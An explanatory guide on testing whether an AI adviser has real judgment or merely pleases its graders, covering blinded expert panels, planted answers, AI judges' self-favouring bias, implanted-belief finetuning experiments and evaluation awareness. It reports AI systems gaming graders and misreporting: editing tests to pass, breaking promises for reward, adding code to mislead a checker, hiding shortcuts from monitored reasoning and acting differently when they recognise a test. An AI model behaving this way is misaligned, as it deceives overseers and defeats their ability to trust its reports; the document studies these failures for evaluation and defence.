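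A clerk who does not rate the pages then removes names and other clues to who wrote each page, such as a mention of a phone call, and uses random numbers to decide which page each specialist reads first. At least two specialists rate each pair, without conferring. They should come from outside the ministry, since colleagues may recognise an analyst's style.

After rating each pair, the specialists guess which page the AI system wrote and say why. Someone guessing at random on 60 pairs would get between 22 and 38 right about 97% of the time, so 50 correct guesses would mean the blinding had failed. The specialists' reasons show whether they spotted the source ("machines always use this phrase") or guessed from the quality, which blinding isn't meant to hide ("this page was better, and I hear the system is good").

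Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used much of this design to compare four AI systems with one another, though not with human answers. They took 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, and recruited 149 American physicians to compare answers in their own specialties. Each physician saw two answers in identical formatting and random order. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost.

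Hiding the names may not have removed all of OpenEvidence's advantages. The questions came from its own users, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, perhaps because regular users were accustomed to its way of answering.

### Why polished prose survives blinding

Blinding hides who wrote a page, but the specialists still see its confident tone and neat structure. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators were misled even though they were blinded.

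In the physicians' ratings, all four systems had more wins than losses on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result. Longer answers can also be better because they include a necessary warning, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that length misled the physicians. The median physician took 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities, which left little time to check a doubtful claim.

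In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 points, on source quality, even though physicians saw the answers without their citations. They may have relied on guidelines and trials named in the text. The results were similar for physicians who saw the citations, but when raters can't see the sources, their ratings partly measure how well-sourced an answer sounds.

### Measuring the panel with planted answers

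The ministry can mix in answers that it already knows to be right or wrong and count how many of each kind the panel approves. This shows how easily the panel is fooled.

Suppose the panel approves 74% of the adviser's answers overall, and 80% of the planted answers that are right. It may be tempting to conclude that about three quarters of the adviser's answers are right, but that depends on the panel's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it approves. Let *a* be the overall approval rate, *t* the approval rate for right answers, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the share of the adviser's answers that are right. The panel's approvals come from right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it accepts:

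*a* = *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. For the panel, it gives:

| False acceptance rate | Calculation | Share of answers that are right | Likelihood ratio for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | (74 − 65) / (80 − 65) | 60% | 1.2 |
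| 41% | (74 − 41) / (80 − 41) | 85% | 2.0 |

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the panel approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. With a ratio of 1.2, the panel's approval of a single page gives the ministry almost no evidence that the page is right.

A poor panel is also harder to correct for. If the ministry plants 50 wrong answers and the panel approves 41% of them, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%, and the share of right answers anywhere from 76% to 89%. If the panel approves 65% of the 50, the result is compatible with anything from none of the adviser's answers being right to 79%. Even 400 planted wrong answers would only narrow that range to between 42% and 70%. (These ranges treat the 74% and 80% as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

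The planted wrong answers must be as persuasive as the adviser's own mistakes. If a clerk invents crude errors, the panel might approve 41% of them but 65% of the adviser's more convincing ones. The ministry would then believe that 85% of the adviser's answers were right when only 60% were.

The adviser itself is a better source of answers to plant. The ministry can give it files from old arms-control disputes in which inspectors later established the facts, and ask questions with definite answers, such as whether a site was producing more than its owner had declared. The ministry can then sort the adviser's answers into right and wrong and plant both kinds among the answers the specialists judge. The specialists must not recognise the disputes, so the ministry may need to change the names and dates.

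### When the rubric is also the training target

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that beat human professionals in all 58 cases of a blind comparison. The researchers started with GPT-5 and gave it 73 teaching cases, with another AI program playing the patient. The system held two consultations for each case. After each consultation, an automated evaluator scored the transcript on a 21-item *rubric*, a list of criteria with a score for each, and wrote down lessons. The researchers' software condensed these lessons into 19 rules for later consultations, without retraining the underlying model.

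The system and 17 practising audiologists then consulted with the same simulated patients in the new cases. Four audiologists, two for each consultation, scored the transcripts without knowing whether the system or a human had conducted the consultation. The system averaged 4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the human audiologists.

The raters used the same 21-item rubric that had guided the system's development, so the system had already received feedback in 146 practice consultations on the qualities that would decide the comparison. Blinding can't correct for this, because an honest rater who follows the rubric will reward whatever the system learned to do to satisfy it.

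Scores on the individual items suggest that the AI system's advantage was partly real and partly due to familiarity with the grading criteria. The largest gap, 1.92 points, was for encouraging patients and giving them a written plan, which is easy to do when the criteria are known. There was no clear difference in avoiding made-up claims. But both raters found that the human audiologist had failed to escalate the case appropriately in 17 consultations, compared with one for the AI system, and such a failure is serious whether or not a rubric lists it.

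The compute-cap adviser's vendor could create the same problem by training it on the ministry's checklist. If the checklist gives credit for two cited sources, an alternative explanation and a statement of what would change the conclusion, an adviser without real judgment can supply all three every time. The ministry should keep its checklist from the vendor, or have specialists who have never seen the vendor's criteria write a second one. If the adviser beats the analysts by 1.3 points on the checklist it was trained on and by 0.2 on the new one, most of its apparent advantage comes from that training.

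### How the choice of judge changes the result

Even without training on the rubric, the verdict can depend on who applies it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A reply was safe if it acknowledged the gap or asked a question, and unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway. Four models replied to each conversation, and four AI judges, one from each model's developer, scored all 200 replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians scored 50 of them without seeing the models' names or the AI judges' verdicts.

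| Judge of the same 50 replies | Share rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| AI judges, on average | 24% |
| More lenient clinician | 30% |
| Majority of the three human raters | 46% |
| Stricter clinician | 48% |

A hospital could conclude that the models were unsafe a quarter or half of the time, depending on who rated the replies. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's ratings fell within the AI judges' range. Some of the disagreement may come from flawed questions. In an audit, Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind these replies were still answerable after the deletion. When the analysis included only clinical questions that really lacked information, the gap between the AI judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points.

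The AI judges also tended to favour models from their own developer, even after Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's general leniency. For GPT-5.5 the effect was about 10 percentage points, and leaving out its developer's judge changed which model appeared safest. The evidence for a general tendency is weaker. Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and got a p-value of 0.04, or about 1 in 24. That is the lowest value the test can produce with four developers, which are too few for strong evidence either way.

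Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their physicians' task to three of the AI models. The AI judges generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. Agreement, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. The exact values mean little because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones changes the figure by about 0.33. Combining the three judges didn't improve agreement (−0.07).

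*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI judges may agree because they share the same bias. The researchers use agreement among AI judges only to weed out unsuitable ones before experts get involved. The experts would then grade independently, without seeing the AI scores, and an AI judge would qualify if it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers have not yet carried out this expert stage.

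Careful instructions can make AI judges more useful. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about how they assess AI answers on the news, turned their reasoning into written standards and built AI judges to apply them. These judges matched expert verdicts on the quality of sources much better than a leading model did without the standards. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, the company that developed the method, so they have an interest in the result.

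AI judges are cheap enough for the ministry to screen thousands of pages. The ministry should test them as it tests human judges, by planting answers it knows to be right or wrong, and should avoid any judge built on the same model as the adviser. If the vendor also used that model as a grader in training, the adviser may have learned to please the judge that is now scoring it.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

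Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared AI systems with the standard it sets for its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its October test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

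In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the best average, meeting 65% of the criteria. Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that they were ready to do 65% of the work.

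The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A grader who read only the write-up and did not check the runs could easily have accepted that finding and missed that the experiment was faulty.

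In November Epoch repeated its test on six models, including two newer ones, and graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

These results differ from the models' positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In October GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index, 169 to 166, but the two tied on Epoch's work. In November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but their work scores were 17 points apart, a difference that a ministry choosing between them by benchmark rank would have had no reason to expect.

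Hong and colleagues don't say whether the October graders knew which model had produced each piece of work, so it is safest to treat the grading as unblinded in both months. Graders who know they are marking a machine's attempt at their own job may be unusually strict, and their opinion of a company's models could affect the ranking. The tests also measured the models against a written standard rather than against employees' work. A real employee's first attempt might also miss some criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't show how far the models are behind the staff.

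The Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, compares AI work with a paid professional's. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators rated Claude Fable 5's work as good as the professional's or better in 15.8% of projects. The best system at the index's launch scored 2.5%. The evaluators treat the professional's work as the "gold-standard", which suggests that they know which work is the professional's.

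### Experts who disagree

Expert raters often disagree, and the usual percentages can hide how much. Suppose two specialists each approve 80% of pages. If they decided at random, they would both approve 64% of pages and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree on 76%, they have covered only a quarter of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

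Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed about three quarters of the time on each quality, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-agreement was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of them. It was 0.09, close to chance, on how easily a reader could verify an answer. With agreement this low, averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be reliable, but a single physician's preference between two answers is not.

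Raters can disagree because a criterion is vague or because their opinions really differ. Goldfarb and colleagues rewrite a criterion if raters keep interpreting it differently. When experts share an understanding of the question and still disagree, they ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. A vote gives an AI judge one answer to copy, but it discards information a minister would want. If five specialists split three to two over an inspection, an adviser that explains both positions may be more useful than one that confidently sides with the three. The ministry should keep the individual ratings and report the split.

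A blind comparison can test whether the system agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. Passing is only weak evidence of judgment, because training on experts' ratings teaches a system to agree with people like them.

### Experts who are poor judges

The experts on a panel can agree with each other and still be wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues summarise research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable only where events follow regular patterns and experts have had long practice with feedback. Emergency doctors see many patients and soon learn how some of them fared, while treaty specialists may see a handful of breaches in a career and learn the truth about some of them years later. Philip Tetlock found that experts did badly at long-range political prediction, a task close to the one the ministry wants its panel to do.

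Experts with wrong expectations may prefer a worse adviser. To check for this, the ministry can ask the specialists what they expect in each planted case before they see any answers, then count their approvals separately. Suppose it finds:

| Planted answer | Share the panel approves |
|---|---|
| Right, as the panel expected | 90% |
| Right, but not what the panel expected | 50% |
| Wrong, but what the panel expected | 75% |
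| Wrong, and not what the panel expected | 20% |

A hollow adviser that always gives the expected answer, and is right 60% of the time, will get 84% approval if the panel approves 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. A sound adviser might be right 80% of the time but surprise the panel with half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. If the panel then approves 70% of its right answers and 47.5% of its wrong ones, its overall approval will be 65.5%. The hollow adviser scores 18.5 points higher, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

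A single overall false acceptance rate would hide this. The ministry needs enough planted answers in all four groups, and it should apply the correction separately to the adviser's expected and unexpected answers. If the formula gives a share above 100% or below zero by more than chance would explain, the planted answers probably don't resemble the adviser's own.

### Preference votes and Llama 4

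The largest blind comparisons of AI systems are public votes, which are especially easy to win with style. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors vote for one of two replies before they learn which models wrote them. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Voters choose their own questions and may not know the right answer.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that a version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had one of the highest ratings on LMArena, where it ranked second at the time. That version was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, and developers couldn't download it. It wrote long, cheerful replies full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. It also changed its own rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge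 for themselves. The version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The voting was blind throughout, and the voters may well have reported their preferences honestly. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop of 30 places doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Still, tuning a model for conversation and then entering it in a vote on conversations is the same mistake as training on the rubric.

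LMArena tries to correct for style by estimating how much it affects votes:

log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + *β* × (style of A − style of B)

Here style means features a program can count, such as length, headings and lists, and *β* is the weight voters seem to give them. Subtracting the style term gives a rating that compares replies as if their style were equal. This can remove the advantage of a long reply, but not that of flattery or false confidence unless someone finds a way to count those too. It can also overcorrect, because some replies are longer for a good reason.

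A vendor may tell the ministry that officials preferred its AI adviser in a blind trial. The ministry should ask whether the trial tested the version now on sale, and whether the officials had any way of knowing which answers were right.

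## Changing what the system believes its grader rewards

Specialists may approve of the adviser's answers because the answers are sound, or because training taught the adviser what specialists like. The most direct way to tell which is to ask the same question while changing what the adviser believes its grader rewards, and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose the ministry has two copies of the compute-cap adviser that differ in one belief. The first copy believes that graders reward high estimates of a breach while officials prefer low ones, and the second believes the opposite. Both read the same file and estimate the chance that the state will exceed the cap by 31 December 2027. Three kinds of adviser would answer differently:

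| What the adviser follows | Copy 1: graders like high estimates, officials like low ones | Copy 2: graders like low estimates, officials like high ones |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | 30% | 30% |
| Its grader | 45% | 18% |
| The officials | 18% | 45% |

A grader's preference for certain numbers is not evidence about the state, so an adviser that follows the evidence should give the same answer in both copies. Unlike the earlier sycophancy test, this one doesn't mention anyone's opinion in the question, so any effect comes from what the adviser already believes.

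### How to implant a belief

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a way to do this in July 2026. They call it contrastive synthetic document finetuning, and it has four steps:

1. Choose two behaviours that are equally good, such as using single or double quotation marks in Python code.
2. Invent a world in which the grader prefers one and another authority, such as users, prefers the other. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
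3. Finetune one copy of the system on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning either preference, and count how often each behaviour appears.

The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers single quotes)

A positive gap means the system sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how AI systems respond, because a system might otherwise just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

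The researchers added the opposing authority because their first approach, which used documents about one authority at a time, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented EU law that required a certain coding style. It changed its behaviour because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, not because it cared about the EU. In the same way, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users share the preference. Documents that put the grader and the users in direct conflict rule out that explanation.

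The ministry would face a similar problem, because an adviser that learns that graders reward high estimates may infer that such estimates are usually right. The documents should therefore attribute the reward to something unrelated to accuracy, such as a software fault that adds points to any estimate above 40%.

For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

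Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. A behaviour that already appears 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 percentage points, so the plain difference between percentages can make a strong effect look small when the rates are near 0% or 100%.

### The broken promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They used two *checkpoints* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are versions saved at different points in its training. Both came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model has to finish a coding task with a file-editing tool, but to get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. It must then either break the promise or fail the task.

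One copy of each checkpoint read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, except those in the last column, which are calculated with the formula above.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference | Log-odds gap |
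|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A model firmly committed to honesty would have kept its promise in both columns, while one that followed its developers would have broken it more often in the second, where the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint broke its promise less often in the second column, so even its 9% is not evidence that it valued honesty.

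The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to that 87% rate before it read any documents. The gap therefore came from the documents about a grader who wants honesty, which made the model keep its word, while the documents about a grader who wants results left its behavior about the same. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent in general. The gap between the two sets was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

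### Does training make models follow the grader more?

Two checkpoints and two tasks could give a misleading picture, so the researchers returned to coding style and tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 coding tasks. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and both directions of each preference.

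Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three rivals, with an estimated probability of essentially 100%. The comparisons without the grader changed much less, though they should have changed too if the model had simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The growth was less certain on one set of realistic programming exercises, where the probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival.

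A later checkpoint might also show a bigger gap because it remembers the documents better. When the researchers asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the preferences about equally well, but the late one mentioned them more often while working, which could have increased the gap. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. That check used little data, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten tasks they had added to their original four. They also compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and the late checkpoint still favoured the grader more.

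These results come from one training run of one model family, and from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI has released, also leaned towards the grader.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

To check that the method would not always identify the grader, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader used a certain way of building lists 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users did not than when the preferences were reversed.

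On the other three sets of tasks, the test still identified the versions that pleased the grader and the leadership, but the user-pleasing version appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the test. When they asked it directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader 99% of the time. Its training also had to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but a ministry that didn't know the version's history would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

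Models from outside the team provided a more independent check. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where passing automatic tests earned the reward, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for the choice between two ways of building lists:

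| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, and the measurements match that impression. Kimi's smaller gap is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little effect on another company's model.

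### Where the measurement can fail

The test's clearest weakness is that a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if two copies of the compute-cap adviser give the same estimate, the training may have failed to instill the belief. Asking both copies what their graders reward is necessary but not sufficient, because models in the study often answered such questions correctly and then failed to use the information in a task. The ministry could also run the procedure on a copy it has deliberately trained to please graders. If the test finds no difference there either, the same result for the real adviser is no evidence either way.

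A positive result can also be misleading, because finetuning may change more than the intended belief, and documents about one authority may be more believable than those about another. Højmark and colleagues point out that a fixed difference in believability can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. But such a difference could distort a single measurement of one adviser, which is what the ministry would have. The ministry can reduce this risk by asking the vendor for a version of the adviser from before it was trained on analysts' ratings and testing both versions.

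Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned copy of the model. The researchers also repeated the finetuning five times on a smaller model and got rates between 82% and 86%. This consistency is reassuring, although any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

The method also depends on the model not noticing that its beliefs have been altered. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and found one, in which a model wondered whether the information might be a red herring. The search could find only suspicions that a model wrote down. The researchers also doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models.

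### Why a statement in the prompt is weaker

A far easier test would be to write in the prompt that graders reward high estimates. Anyone who can use the adviser could run it in an afternoon. Højmark and colleagues tried this kind of test with preferences about coding style, and it worked on models that they had instructed to serve a particular authority. It also detected a tendency to follow the grader's preferences in both o3 checkpoints. It couldn't show which checkpoint had the stronger tendency, because the early one sometimes had the larger gap, depending on where the preferences appeared in the prompt.

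Their main explanation is that an open conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test. A capable model may then work out what the tester hopes to see. In one example, a model decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer looked like loyalty to users even though it was seeking reward.

Adding one line to a prompt can reverse the result of the prompt test. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 shifted towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a line labelling the task "subtle_bug", it shifted away from the grader by 9 and 5 points. A tester would have called the same model reward-seeking without the label and slightly averse to its grader with it. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its response to anything in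 a prompt.

The ministry can still use the prompt version as a first screen. If the adviser's estimate jumps from 30% to 45% when a note mentions how graders award points, something is wrong, whatever the cause. If the estimate stays at 30%, the adviser may be following the evidence, or it may have recognised that the note was a test.

### When a system recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition, stated or not, that somebody is testing it. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a safety test in which a machine was about to dispense a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model found the prescription. In its reasoning, it called the situation a classic safety test and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be. It decided to raise the alarm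 but not to intervene. That may be the right decision, but a tester can't tell whether the model would make it in a real pharmacy.

Sometimes a test is unusable because the model recognises that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

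Recognising a test helps a system less with scored forecasts than with questions about false premises, recommendations or candour, where it can often guess the approved answer. An adviser that recognises a test question about next year's chip exports still doesn't know what those exports will be, so it can't fake a good Brier score. It could, however, give its honest estimate in the test and a more welcome one to a minister. To make tests harder to recognise, the ministry should put the questions inside ordinary files, in the format its officials use, and send them through the same accounts at ordinary times.

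### Evidence from internal activity

A system may recognise a test or think about its grader without writing about it. Researchers with access to the model can look for this in its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two methods.

To build a *probe*, the tester averages the system's internal activity on prompts that describe a test, and separately on matching prompts that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the tester measures how strongly the activity on new text points that way. An *activation verbalizer* turns the activity at one point in the text into a short description, which a language model checks for signs that the system suspects a test.

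Anthropic used the verbalizer and the model's own text to look for awareness of testing in simulated conversations from its safety audits, after removing those that openly mentioned testing. It found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and none in 83.0%. In most of the aware turns, the model wrote nothing about its suspicion, so a tester who read only its output would have missed it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% in internal activity only, 0.8% in the text only and 0.3% in both.

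As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from its employees' real coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven. This suggests the method rarely raises false alarms on ordinary work. It may raise more in tense, high-stakes conversations, which most of those sessions were not.

A probe can show that a model represents being tested, but not whether that representation affects its behaviour. To check, researchers can suppress the direction the probe found and run the test again. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no clear effect, so the change probably came from reducing the model's awareness of being tested.

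The system card for Mythos 5 applies these methods to graders. In coding exercises where a model could easily exploit its grader, Anthropic found that internal signs of thinking about the grader increased during training. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), the card reports these signs in about 24% of training episodes in those exercises, with signs in 6% that the model was exploiting the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite around 5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but that figure covers a different sample of episodes.

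When Anthropic suppressed the grader-related activity, the model's reward fell, and it less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions. The code changed little. This matters to the ministry because officials could easily mistake those habits for care and candour.

Internal methods are still unreliable for measurement. The probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared probes, verbal descriptions and a follow-up question that asked the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. These measures also agreed only weakly. According to the probes, test scenarios based on real coding sessions looked about as natural as real work, but the other two measures showed markedly more awareness. The follow-up question may also create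 the suspicion it is meant to detect. The sparse autoencoder, another method for picking out concepts in the model's activity, failed to find any grader awareness.

With measures this inconsistent, a positive finding from several of them is worth investigating, but a low reading from one is little reassurance.

### Why clean reasoning proves little

Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but searching that reasoning for remarks about graders can mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives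 this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can leave out the grader even when nobody has penalised the model for mentioning it. In one training episode described in Anthropic's April card, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused line of code saying it had not. The verbalizer's output described the line as a trick to mislead a checker, but the model wrote nothing about checking. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader caused the behaviour. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of the two o3 checkpoints, the models reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

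The likelihood ratio shows how much a penalty can reduce the value of clean reasoning. Suppose 98% of sound advisers write reasoning that never mentions pleasing graders. Without a penalty, 50% of hollow advisers do the same, and with one, 85% do. A ministry that starts out thinking its adviser equally likely to be sound or hollow would then reach these estimates:

| What the ministry reads | Chance that the adviser is sound, no penalty | Chance that the adviser is sound, after a penalty |
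|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 66% | 54% |
| Reasoning about pleasing graders | 4% | 12% |

The percentages are invented, but in general, penalizing admissions makes their absence nearly useless as evidence, although an admission that still appears remains strong evidence. The ministry should ask the vendor whether training rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, even by accident.

### Who can run these tests

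Implanting a belief requires finetuning, so the tester needs either the model's *weights* (the numbers set by training) or a service that finetunes the model on the tester's documents. Højmark and colleagues used such a service for the open models and worked with OpenAI on o3. Reading or suppressing internal activity requires access to the model while it runs. A ministry that can reach its adviser only through a website can't use either method.

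If the vendor built the adviser on an open model and hands over the finished weights, the ministry can hire a laboratory to run the whole test. Otherwise, before buying, it should make sure the contract gives it or an independent tester the access the test requires. The tester should write the documents and keep them from the vendor, which could otherwise train the adviser to ignore them. The basic test needs two finetuned copies of the adviser. A control that leaves out the grader, such as one contrasting officials with the treaty's secretariat, needs two more.

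### Good judgment that follows the grader

An AI system that follows its grader may still be able to judge well. Højmark and colleagues found a clear case while checking what their models remembered. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership had been trained on documents in which EU law preferred one coding style and the leadership preferred another. Asked which style EU law preferred, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. In many of its wrong answers, it correctly recalled both preferences in its reasoning but still named the leadership's. After training on the documents about EU law alone, it answered correctly every time.

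The compute-cap adviser might likewise work out that a breach is 10% likely but report 60% because it expects analysts to approve. The ministry can look for this hidden ability by training a third copy on documents describing graders who ignore the prose and score every forecast against the outcome. If the original adviser has a Brier score of 0.20 on new questions and the third copy scores 0.12, the adviser could forecast better than it did. If both score 0.20, the adviser may be unable to forecast better, or the training may not have changed what the third copy believes about its graders.

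Conversely, an adviser that ignores its grader's preferences may still have poor judgment. If training has taught the adviser to judge states by their speeches, both of the ministry's original copies might give the belligerent state that cannot buy chips a 60% chance of a breach, whatever they believe about their graders.

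## Deciding how much reliance the results justify

Suppose the ministry has run all six kinds of test on the compute-cap adviser and must now decide what its officials may use it for. No single result is enough to decide this, because a system that only pleases its graders could pass any one of the tests.

| Test | What it needs | What a failure shows | What a pass rules out | How a hollow system could still pass |
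|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Hundreds of forecasts filed before the outcomes | Its estimates are worse than the baseline's | Merely reciting averages or the analysts' views, if it beats both | Copying market prices or finding leaked answers |
| Consistency checks | Linked questions in separate sessions | At least one answer is wrong | Large contradictions among the questions asked | Copying a consistent but wrong picture |
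| Changes of wording and fact | Paired cases, with the right direction agreed beforehand | It follows the wording or ignores a relevant fact | Giving every case the same answer | Reacting only to facts that graders notice, if testers change only those |
| Unfamiliar and adversarial cases | New cases that specialists can still judge | A blind spot or an outdated habit | A high failure rate on the kind of case sampled | Meeting only cases where the graders' favourite answer is right |
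| Blind comparison with experts | Outside specialists and planted answers | The panel finds its advice worse than an analyst's | Advice that specialists can easily see is poor | Writing what the panel expects |
| Changed beliefs about the grader | Permission to finetune copies | Its answers depend on what it thinks graders reward | Strong dependence of that kind, if a control shows that the method works | Following old habits that no longer depend on any belief |

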